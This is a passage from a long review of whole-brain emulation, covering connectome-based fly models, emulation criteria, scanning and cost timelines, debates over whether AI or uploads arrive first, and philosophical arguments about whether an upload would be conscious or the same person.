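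The virtual fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking. The trained network had learned to walk by using the worm's brain as a convenient source of varied signals. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they report no test of this. In its assessment, the journal eLife called the evidence for the main claim solid but said more extensive analyses would strengthen the study.

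The experiment shows that realistic movement is very weak evidence for a brain model if the modellers have trained a component between the brain and the body. It doesn't show that the movement of Eon's fly is equally weak evidence. Eon trained its controllers to walk, but says it set the links from brain to controllers by hand, so the brain model still affects when the fly turns, stops or eats. A better test of Eon's model would be to scramble its wiring, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the fly still reaches the banana.

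The same caution applies when the brain and body come from the same species. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that has the fly connectome's layout and learned several kinds of movement by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It worked even without synapse counts or neurotransmitter types, which the paper presents as a sign of how useful the wiring pattern is. The pattern may be useful for machine learning, but a network that doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition can't be working the way a fly's brain does.

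### Flies playing video games

The release of the male fly's connectome led to a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026 in which fly brains appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concludes that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't include a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. It barely used what it saw, so it had more or less memorised when to swing.

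Other projects trained a flexible program to interpret the connectome's activity, as in the digital sphinx, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until it could play a game. The second approach replaces the strengths measured in the fly with ones that earn rewards in the game. Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly, but enjoyed the stunts and thinks some real science may come of them.

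### An untrained brain and nerve cord

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, includes the scrambling test that Eon's demonstration lacked. It models the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with 172,433 neurons. The model keeps all the parameter values from Shiu's model, and nothing in the network is trained. One fixed rule converts smells and approaching objects into firing in sensory neurons. A second fixed rule converts the firing of leg motor neurons into steps, and uses signals from a pair of steering neurons and from the mushroom body, the learning centre, to turn the fly.

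The researchers ran 20 virtual flies through nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 sources of odour.

| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The first version's leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

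The difference between 95 and 18 per cent is the best evidence so far that a fly's wiring can guide a body without training. All the versions with a brain used the same two rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. The result with the mushroom body disabled is less surprising, because the researchers chose to steer the fly partly by the mushroom body's output. The stepping is also ready-made, since the second rule can only turn motor activity into forward steps.

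The preprint's failures are as useful as its successes. Before putting the network in a body, the researchers wrote down what should happen in 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know, and seven behaved as predicted. A pathway generally carried a signal if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input. The last link of the escape reflex failed. In a real fly, that link relies partly on gap junctions that the map doesn't include. When the researchers added connections by hand to stand in for them, the signal got through.

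The steering error was more worrying. Activating one steering neuron made the virtual fly turn away from the neuron's side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. When the researchers added random background activity throughout the network, the neuron reduced activity on its own side, as it should, but by slightly less than they had required for a pass. This looks like the same problem that affected Phantom in Shiu's model, since inhibition has little effect when there is no background activity to reduce.

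The model's sense of smell had a different problem. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells. In the model, any odour activated about 68 per cent, and most of them kept firing after the odour had gone. One reason may be a neuron called APL, which normally inhibits these cells. The software had misidentified APL's transmitter, so in the model it excited them instead. Fly biologists can spot this mistake because they have studied APL for years. Someone emulating a human brain would lack that knowledge for most of its cells.

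Minnick and colleagues also added a simple form of learning, in which dopamine weakens the mushroom body's output synapses. Training could make the fly avoid an odour it had previously approached. But in tests outside the body, training on one odour weakened the response to a second odour just as much. The fly learned to tell them apart only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value, a correction that didn't come from the wiring diagram.

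### Zebrafish and mice

Most zebrafish models cover single circuits, because researchers are still completing the young fish's connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one that uses partial wiring to predict activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. Others control a virtual fish that swims along with a moving scene, as real fish do.

Researchers have built detailed models of pieces of mouse cortex, but algorithms inferred most of the wiring from statistics. The best-known effort, the Blue Brain Project, set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project later took on related goals, with a budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Schons says that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

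### Does anything count as an emulation?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* proposes minimum criteria for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, represent different cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single point, and run at the timescale of spikes. The last two requirements are easy to meet, but the first three rule out the leading candidates.

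| Model | Share of neurons | Wiring | Cell types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 45% | Based on the worm's connectome, with fitted strengths | Several |
| Fly vision (Lappalainen and colleagues) | About a third of the brain | Pieced together from partial maps | 64 |
| Shiu and colleagues | 91% of the brain | One fly's connectome | Excitatory or inhibitory only |
| Minnick and colleagues | Practically all, including the nerve cord | One fly's connectome | Excitatory or inhibitory only |

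OpenWorm aims to cover the whole worm, but its wiring comes from several animals and many of its cell properties come from other species. Shiu's model includes enough neurons to pass the 90 per cent threshold in the full report but not the 95 per cent threshold on the report's website. Eon's fly uses the same brain model and adds a visual system with 64 cell types, but the visual system hardly affects what the fly does.

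On a strict reading, nothing qualifies as an emulation. The two whole-brain fly models come closest, and someone who counts "excitatory" and "inhibitory" as a diversity of cell types could reasonably call the October 2026 model an emulation, though a poor one. Shiu co-wrote the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon, but the criteria don't seem to favour his company, since its fly doesn't clearly meet them.

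Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing models on ten features. They found that no model did well on all ten and that some features were missing from every model. The minimum criteria are easier to satisfy because they don't require learning or neuromodulators, so a simulated fly could count as an emulation even if it could never form a memory. Modellers could probably meet these criteria soon by giving each type of cell in a whole-fly model its own properties, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for vision.

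## In what order would uploading technology arrive?

Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success criteria includes achievements as different as mapping a fly's brain and copying a particular person. It can be used to judge how far the field has come.

| Rung | What it requires | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions | Good lists of fly cell types, but few measured properties |
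| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Done for the worm and the fly |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that every scanned object has its properties | Not done for any animal |
| 3. Functional emulation | A substantial range of basic brain activity, such as sleeping or waking states | Some reflexes in fly models |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of the species' behaviour and learning | Not done |
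| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills | Not done |
| 6a. Social role | The ability to fill a role, such as a human job | Not done |
| 6b. Mind | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had | Not done |
| 6c. Personal identity | Continuation of the original person | Not done |

Rung 2 requires data on the electrical properties of cells and synapses as well as the wiring, and researchers still lack most of the electrical data even for the worm. The whole-brain fly models fall short of rung 3 because their neurons do not fire until something excites them, whereas a living brain is active even in sleep.

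The roadmap suggests testing for rung 5 by training an animal, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation remembers the training. Flies can learn to avoid an odour, so they would be good subjects if the scan showed which synapses had changed in strength.

The top three rungs don't have to come in order. Hanson's economy needs only 6a, because an em with garbled childhood memories might still be an excellent lawyer. Someone who hopes to survive as an upload needs 6c. Sandberg and Bostrom consider 6b and 6c partly philosophical, and their feasibility study covers only rungs 1 to 5.

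### Three ways to read a brain

There are three proposed routes from a living person to an upload. Technicians could preserve the brain and cut it up, scan it while the person is alive, or replace it piece by piece with artificial parts.

Destructive scanning is the only one of these that has produced a connectome. It needs much faster machines and better chemical labelling, but laboratories already carry out each basic step on small pieces of tissue. Its drawback is that the person must die or already be dead. Mistakes would also be permanent, because a molecule the scan missed could not be recorded later.

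A non-destructive scanner would have to image a moving brain. In cats, each heartbeat shifts brain tissue by 0.11 to 0.27 millimetres, which is thousands of times the width of the thinnest axons. The scanner would also have to image through about 15 centimetres of brain without heating or poisoning it or changing what the person was thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that, even in principle, only magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could do this from outside the head. But water molecules drift during an MRI scan, which limits the resolution in living tissue to about 7.7 micrometres, and tracing neurons requires voxels several hundred times narrower.

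Freezing the brain would stop the drift, but smaller voxels also give weaker signals. Each time the voxels become half as wide, the ratio of signal to noise falls by a factor of eight. Averaging repeated scans improves this ratio only with the square root of the scanning time, so making up the loss takes 64 times as long. Going from 7.7 micrometres to 15 nanometres requires nine halvings:

$$64^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{16}$$

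At that rate, a one-hour scan at the coarser resolution would take about two trillion years at the finer one. Stronger magnets and better detectors would help, but the gap is enormous.

Another proposal is to send a trillion tiny machines into the brain to record neurons from close by. The fibres carrying their data would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the volume of blood in the brain, and might block circulation. Nobody has built such machines, and a record of the neurons' activity might not reveal their connections or the person's memories.

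Gradual replacement, the procedure in Moravec's *Mind Children*, is harder still. A device would have to measure a piece of living brain, build a working substitute, and connect it to the surrounding cells at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre, without interrupting the person's thoughts. The procedure appeals to people who worry about whether they would survive being copied all at once. But as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, anyone with this technology could use it to take a brain apart and scan it. That would be easier, because a preserved brain doesn't move or have to keep working. Destructive scanning will therefore almost certainly come first, though people might prefer gradual replacement later.

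### What if computers come last?

An em requires scans, cell models and computers, so the first ems will appear when whichever of these is last to become good enough is ready. The order matters because computers get cheaper whether or not the scans and cell models are ready.

Suppose a $600 million supercomputer could run one em at human speed today. Its price, spread over five years, would be $120 million a year. Suppose also that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. The table shows what the first ems would cost, excluding electricity and staff, depending on the year cell models arrived, if scanning was already ready.

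| Cell models ready | Yearly hardware cost of one em | Ems that $1 billion a year could run |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $120 million | 8 |
| 2036 | $7.5 million | 130 |
| 2046 | $470,000 | 2,100 |
| 2056 | $29,000 | 34,000 |

If the cell models were ready now, computers would be the limiting factor. A government or a very rich company might run a few ems for research, but an em would cost more than a $100,000-a-year lawyer until about 2052. Wages would hardly change before then, and legislators would have about 25 years to debate the copying of ems.

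People would also have had plenty of warning. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so at the same rate of progress, a project with a fixed budget could emulate a mouse about 25 years before it could emulate a person.

If the cell models arrived in 2056, the first reliable em would already cost less than most professionals. Employers could copy it at once, using computers they had bought for other work. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that such a breakthrough could take researchers quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans, leaving society little time to prepare. Before the breakthrough, the effort might seem to be failing, since researchers with better computers and scanners would keep producing models that didn't work.

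Scanning could be the last technology to arrive, either because nobody knew how to record some essential molecule or because the scanning method worked but was slow. In the first case, discovering how to record the molecule could bring a sudden breakthrough. In the second, the pace would depend on how many microscopes someone was willing to buy, so governments and investors would have more control. The first few brains scanned might then supply most of the ems, because one scan is enough for any number of copies. There would then be even fewer clans than Hanson predicts, and they would depend more on who was scanned first.

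Extra money helps more with slow scanners or expensive computers than with missing knowledge. A billion dollars would buy more microscopes, but researchers might still not learn how a synapse changes over a month.

### Could one project pull ahead?

The number of computers available when the first em works also affects whether its makers could get far ahead of everyone else. In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson expected developers to find large savings at first by simplifying the emulation, and then to start selling ems once they cost much less than human workers. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) that the developers might do better to keep the ems and have them work on improving emulation.

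Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, $s$, is the number of researcher-years already spent on em design. The project has $h$ units of hardware, and each unit can run $e$ em researchers. Because research makes ems more efficient, $e$ depends on $s$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

Whatever the form of $e$, a project with 1,000 times as much hardware finishes the same research 1,000 times faster. If computers come last, $h$ is small and the first ems add little to the human research team. If cell models come last, a government could give the project a large share of the country's data centres, and millions of em researchers could start work immediately. But the equation assumes that a thousand researchers can do in a day what one does in a thousand days, and it leaves out the time experiments on living cells take.

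Hanson answered that being good at making ems doesn't make a firm better at finding cheaper ways to make them. A firm that uses an em for research, he argued, gives up the rent it could have earned on that em, and competitors can spend their own money on research too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI theorist, objected that the leading firm would get its researchers at cost while its rivals paid the market price. Shulman added that as long as only one project knew how to make affordable ems, it would get far more research per dollar than anyone else.

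Hanson's reply works if the leader rents ems to everyone, because rivals can then hire the same researchers, but it is weaker if the leader keeps its ems to itself. The leader would be more likely to do so if cell models arrived late, since a single secret discovery could then make a large stock of existing computers much more valuable. If everyone were waiting for cheaper computers instead, several projects would probably succeed at about the same time.

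### A simulation of 100,000 futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate which requirement would come last. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg drew:

- a level of detail, usually close to level 5 (electrophysiology), which determined how much computing power the em needed;
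- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off;
- a year within the next three decades when serious work on whole-brain scanning would begin, and a further period, typically about ten years, before it succeeded;
- a date for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model, with a much wider spread.

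The first em arrives when all three requirements are ready:

$$T_{\text{em}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\, T_{\text{scanning}},\, T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Sandberg repeated the exercise with a different set of computing data and with a curve that never levels off.

| Version | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Last requirement | Runs with no em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% |
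| Other computing data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% | 51% |
| Curve that never levels off | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually hardware | None |

In the runs with no em, computers never became good enough. Sandberg left these runs out when he calculated the medians, so in the main version the chance of an em by 2064 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* quotes the 2064 median without mentioning that it excludes these runs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Even the 40 per cent estimate depends on the scanning and neuroscience problems having solutions.

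The model also estimates how many ems $1 million could run when the first one arrives. If hardware comes last, the first em takes the project's whole budget of $1 million to $1 billion, so $1 million could run between a thousandth of an em and one em. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, the same money could run hundreds of ems and, in extreme cases, billions. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which combine a surprisingly simple brain with decades of cheaper computing.

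Sandberg says that the alternative versions don't drastically change his conclusions. But the choice of curve alone moves the median by 51 years, so the model can't narrow down the date much. He also admits that the model mostly combines his own guesses. It is more useful for showing how the arrival date and the number of early ems depend on which requirement comes last.

The 8 per cent figure for scanning is probably too low, since Sandberg capped the computing budget but not the cost of scanning. The 56 per cent figure for hardware may be too high. If a few compartments per neuron are enough, a machine like El Capitan, which costs less than his largest budgets, is already roughly powerful enough to run one em. If each neuron needs 10,000 compartments, powerful enough computers could still arrive last.

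The roadmap's analysis of funding also suggests that hardware will arrive early. Games, business and science all create demand for better computers, while few people outside brain emulation need to identify every synapse in a whole brain. The AI boom has widened this gap in demand. Cell models or scanning now look more likely than computers to arrive last, which makes a sudden start more likely than Sandberg's main version implies.

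### Current timelines and budgets

Schons estimated in his Asimov Press essay that a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive in the late 2040s. He assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, and he calls both estimates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could easily arrive ten years later and the human 20 to 50 years later. His budget for the human emulation is lower than the roughly $100 billion he estimates for a human connectome alone, so mapping would have to become much cheaper first.

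Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain by March 2028. This is far more ambitious than the US government's mapping programme, which aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon could fill in the rest with statistical estimates, but the result would be what the roadmap calls an "organism simulation", based on what is known about a species instead of on one animal. Such a model might be useful, but it would lack most of what the scanned mouse had learned.

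Hanson estimates that the technology will be ready within roughly a century, which is compatible with both Schons's and Sandberg's dates. His estimate is so broad that little in the next few decades could prove it wrong.

### Will artificial intelligence come first?

In 1994, Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. Computers could match the brain's processing power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Programmers in 1994 could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners had, and Hanson expected software to keep lagging behind hardware in this way. Uploading would avoid the problem by copying software that had already evolved in the brain.

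Hanson later made a stronger claim in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, writing that even if ems take many centuries, they will still arrive before programmers reach human-level AI by the usual methods. He reasoned that AI would take centuries at past rates of progress.

Progress since then has been much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of this measure's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, the length would grow from one hour to 2,048 hours, about a working year, in under four years.

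This extrapolation may fail because a test needs tasks that someone can score, and many jobs consist of vaguer work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) favors extrapolating how much AI speeds up programming, partly because it is easier to estimate how large that speed-up would be once AI could automate coding. Either way, AI that can automate programming may not be able to replace most workers.

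Hanson's original essay allowed for AI that beat people at many specific tasks. He called AI "hard" as long as a large cut in human labour would cause a large fall in output. That is still true of the world economy in 2026, so AI progress has not yet refuted this part of his argument. But his scenario also requires AI to be harder than uploading, which now looks unlikely because AI systems already do a growing amount of paid work, while nobody has convincingly emulated a fly.

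AGI forecasts differ enough to leave some doubt about whether AGI or ems would come first. AISafety.info says that many researchers expect AGI before 2050 or even 2030, while others, including Hanson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think it could take more than a century. If the longer forecasts are right, ems could easily come first.

AISafety.info gives another reason to expect AI first. The research needed to copy a brain would probably reveal enough about how brains work to help people build a brain-like AI sooner. Similarly, aircraft designers could learn from birds without building a mechanical bird. This argument is stronger if Byrnes is right, and Hanson wrong, about how well modellers must understand a brain's circuits before they can copy it.

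Hanson does not seem to have changed his mind. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human-level intelligence first. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised his estimate of the chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide to the future to 80 per cent, from at least 5 per cent. According to AISafety.info, he still believed as of 2024 that ems would come before other cheap AGI.

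### Would AI bring uploading soon afterwards?

Powerful AI could trace neurons, design experiments and look for better cell models, so it might bring uploading forward by decades. But someone would still have to preserve, cut, stain and photograph a brain. If scanning one in a decade takes 30,000 electron microscopes, scanning it in a year takes 300,000. Faster machines would reduce that number, but somebody would have to build and test them. Researchers would also want to emulate a mouse before risking a person, and to watch it long enough to see whether it learned normally. Uploading therefore seems likely to arrive at least a year or two after human-level AI, and possibly much later.

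This delay matters to anyone who hopes uploads will make the arrival of powerful AI safer. An upload would start with a human's values, so copies of a trusted person might seem better suited than an unfamiliar AI to supervise other systems or make important decisions. But uploads would have to arrive before AI had taken over that role, which might require governments to hold AI back for years. The copies would also have to be accurate enough to deserve the trust people placed in the original.

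They would also have to be affordable. A $600 million computer that lasts five years costs about $14,000 an hour, so running an em on it at human speed would cost far more than employing the person it was copied from. A government might pay that for a few unusually trusted people, but it couldn't staff a large organisation with them. Computers would get cheaper, but that would make AI cheaper too.

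AI would also remove much of the reason to invest in uploading. Hanson expected investors to pay for the first uploads because of the wages those uploads could earn. If AI already did the same work for less, the money would have to come from people who wanted to live longer, study the brain or preserve a particular person.

### What would be left of Hanson's model?

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) distinguished between his predictions that would hold with any factory-made worker and those that require a copied human mind. He called such a worker a "robot", meaning any machine that can replace people in most jobs and whose software can be copied.

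If AI comes first, Hanson's arguments about rapid growth, falling wages and rich asset owners still apply, because they require only that factories can produce and copy workers. He thought that only "very draconian" global intervention could stop human wages from falling to the cost of the competing machines.

Hanson's predictions about the workers themselves depend on those workers being ems. He expected ems to fall in love, argue and gossip because they would remember being human. AI developers don't have to copy particular people, so their systems need not belong to clans or want leisure, friends or a comfortable retirement. Hanson's comparison of humans to pensioners is also weaker for AI, since an AI might not need the laws and financial institutions that protect human property.

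Uploads could still exist in such a world, but they would probably not multiply as Hanson predicted. Suppose an AI does contract law for $1,000 a year. The uploaded lawyer from his 1994 example won't work for less than $5,000, so her copies couldn't find work or earn wages to repay a loan for their computers. She could pay for copies out of her savings, or a relative might pay to keep her running. The number of uploads would then depend on how much people were willing to spend on them.

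## Would an upload be the same person?

An upload could talk and act exactly as a particular woman did and still have no experiences. It could also have experiences but be a new person who remembers her life. If her brain were copied perfectly, the upload would behave as she did, but we might still not know whether it was conscious or whether it was her. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore put consciousness and personal identity at separate levels on their scale of success for brain emulation.

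In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would presumably have the same kinds of experience as Chalmers, but if someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him. So a copy may be conscious without being the same person as the original.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that an upload "must act just as if it feels", because it acts like the original, and that many people will therefore believe it does feel. He is probably right that people will believe this, but an accurate copy of a woman who says she is conscious will say the same thing whether or not it is conscious. Because interviewing an em won't show whether it feels anything, philosophers have relied on thought experiments.

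### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation in similar terms.

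Chalmers begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show. He supposes that a silicon copy of him, called Robot, has his functional organisation but no experiences.

1. Imagine a long series of beings between Chalmers and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron and responds to every input as the neuron did. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons remain.
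2. All these beings behave in the same way, because each has the same functional organisation.
3. Chalmers is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot is in the same situation and experiences nothing. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish in a single step or fade gradually.
4. If it vanishes in a single step, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again would switch a whole field of experience off and on. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
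5. If it fades, then Joe, a being halfway along the series, sees only a tepid pink and hears only a distant rumble. Yet he insists that the uniforms are bright and the crowd is loud. He is rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are very hard to believe, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Most critics attack step 5. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises he is going blind and then hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would be a new mental state, and nothing in his head could produce it, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway.

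Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers says their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is failing badly, and that Chalmers can call it healthy only by assuming that health depends on functional organisation alone. This is a good objection, because Joe seems healthy on the basis of his normal behaviour, and the dispute is about whether normal behaviour guarantees normal experience.

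*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), which reports Block's objection, describes a way for experience to disappear without Joe ever being wrong about it. The paper compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. If consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, it may likewise become unclear whether Joe's mixture of neurons and chips still counts as a brain. It would then be unclear whether he has the original vivid experience, but he would never have a fainter one.

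This reply is harder to defend if surgeons begin with the neurons that handle vision, because one would then expect Joe to lose his sight, keep his hearing and be wrong when he says he can see. Mogensen avoids this by suggesting that each part of the brain's activity is conscious only as part of the whole pattern. That assumption is controversial, but it gives opponents of Chalmers a consistent position. Chalmers himself presents his argument as plausible rather than as a proof.

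Chalmers also argues that Robot would have the same experiences as he does, and would not, for example, see blue where he sees red. He imagines surgeons installing a silicon backup for part of his brain, with a switch between the two circuits. If the circuits produced different experiences, an apple could turn from red to blue and back while he watched, and he would notice nothing, which he finds absurd. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from either circuit, introspection could easily miss a real change.

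### Integrated information

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, functional organisation is not enough for consciousness. The theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), which is roughly how much a system's causal structure would change if one cut the system into parts. If two switches each copy the other's last position, cutting the influence in either direction changes how the pair behaves, so the pair is integrated. If the second switch copies the first but does not affect it, there is no influence in that direction to cut, and Φ is zero.

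Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch conclude that a digital computer running a perfect model of a person's brain would not be conscious as the person was. As Shanahan (2015) explains in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, they reason that each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the machine, so the computer would probably break down into many small systems, each with a very low Φ. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example in which the causal structure of a simple computer differs greatly from that of the system it simulates.

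Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer running it. Chalmers grants that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. These comparisons can't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious, because the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

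The theory allows for consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends the theory, says that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. An em might therefore be conscious on a suitable neuromorphic machine and lose nearly all of its consciousness when its owner moved it to an ordinary data centre, even though it would keep working and notice nothing.

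If every chip in Chalmers's series connects to the others as the original neuron did, Robot might keep a high Φ. An ordinary computer is different, because one processor does the work of many cells in turn. Chalmers extends his series to cover this case by imagining tiny people who replace the neurons and then take over each other's tasks, until one person does all the work from written records. The behaviour stays the same throughout, so a defender of the theory has to say that experience disappears as the tasks are combined, without anyone being able to report it.

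Shanahan tests the theory by imagining that someone secretly replaces Tononi's neurons with digital ones. The result, Twin Tononi, still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. If he saw a scan of his own head, he would have to deny what he sees, deny his own consciousness or withdraw his objection to the idea that functional organisation is enough for consciousness. Shanahan thinks he would withdraw the objection.

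In a harsher version, someone tortures Twin Tononi, erases the memory and switches the biological neurons back on. According to the theory, nobody has suffered. Shanahan offers the real Tononi $10,000 to go through this and predicts that no one who holds the theory would accept. He may be right, but refusing would show only that the person has doubts. Someone 90 per cent sure of the theory could sensibly turn down $10,000 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of torture.

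Shanahan has a better argument about self-knowledge. Tononi says he is certain that he is conscious, but he hasn't measured his own Φ, and its value plays no part in causing him to say so, so it is hard to see why his certainty should count for more than his twin's. Shanahan admits that functionalists, who explain consciousness by functional organisation, face the same difficulty, because people don't learn that they are conscious by inspecting their functional organisation either.

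### Does consciousness need living tissue?

Some critics doubt that silicon could do everything a neuron does. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) cites an argument that complex, integrated functions such as consciousness impose more fine-grained physical constraints than functions that can be split into independent parts. If no chip can meet those constraints, nobody could build Robot, and Chalmers's principle, even if true, would never apply to an em. Experiments could help to resolve this dispute over how much detail an emulation needs.

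Others hold that silicon would lack consciousness even if it did everything a neuron does. Mogensen compares consciousness on this view to water, which is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and that no one has found a difference between them that would explain why only neurons could be. That is a fair reply, but the evidence still favors brains, because everyone knows from their own case that a brain can be conscious and nobody has confirmed that a computer can.

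Real ems would also be less exact than Robot. Hanson would accept an em that performed like a human brain on mild drugs, but it would lack the original's fine-grained organisation, so Chalmers's argument doesn't strictly cover it. People on mild drugs are conscious, which suggests small departures from normal brain function do little harm to consciousness. But their brains are still made of neurons, so the comparison can't reassure someone who thinks neurons are essential.

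### Copying Dave

Now suppose that uploads are conscious. Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming his brain. There are then two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and they cannot both be Dave in the strict sense of being one and the same individual:

$$\text{Dave} = \text{BioDave} \ \text{ and } \ \text{Dave} = \text{DigiDave} \ \Rightarrow \ \text{BioDave} = \text{DigiDave}$$

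BioDave might be eating lunch while DigiDave is at work in a virtual office, so they are two people. Most of us would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and his marriage. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain survives, it would be odd if destroying the brain made him Dave. This is Chalmers's main argument that a destructive scan would kill the person.

The main theories of personal identity give different answers in five cases:

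| Case | Psychological continuity | Closest continuer | Branching identity | We are animals | Unbroken path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys the brain and one copy runs | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave dies | Dave dies |
| A copy runs while the original lives | Both continue Dave | The original is Dave | Both are Dave | The original is Dave | The original is Dave |
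| The scan destroys the brain and two copies run | Both continue Dave | A tie, so neither is Dave | Both are Dave | Dave dies | Dave dies |
| Chips gradually replace the brain | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave survives only while the animal does | Doubtful |
| Dave dies and yesterday's scan runs | Dave survives, minus a day | Dave survives | Dave survives, minus a day | Dave dies | Dave dies |

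On the psychological view, people persist through overlapping chains of memory, character and intention. A destructive upload preserves these chains, but a second copy would too. One could add that Dave survives only if exactly one person continues him, but then running a copy in the next room would end Dave's existence without touching his brain.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of this debate, concluded that people should care about psychological continuity rather than identity. Suppose surgeons moved each half of a man's brain into a different body and both halves worked. He can't be identical to both of the resulting people, but he can be psychologically continuous with both. If only one half had survived, people would say the operation had saved him, and the survival of the other half can hardly make things worse for him.

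Parfit's view makes branching much less troubling, but it has unwelcome results. If an assassin came for BioDave a week after the scan, DigiDave's safety would be little comfort to him. The view also doesn't settle which of them legally owns the house.

Michael Cerullo proposes instead that identity can branch, so BioDave and DigiDave have equal claims to be Dave. This fits with both of them remembering Dave's childhood and feeling that they are him. But "being the same person" then can't obey the rule in the formula above, because BioDave and DigiDave are not the same person. It is also hard to say what Dave should expect to see after the scan. He won't see the lunch and the office together, because neither mind has access to the other.

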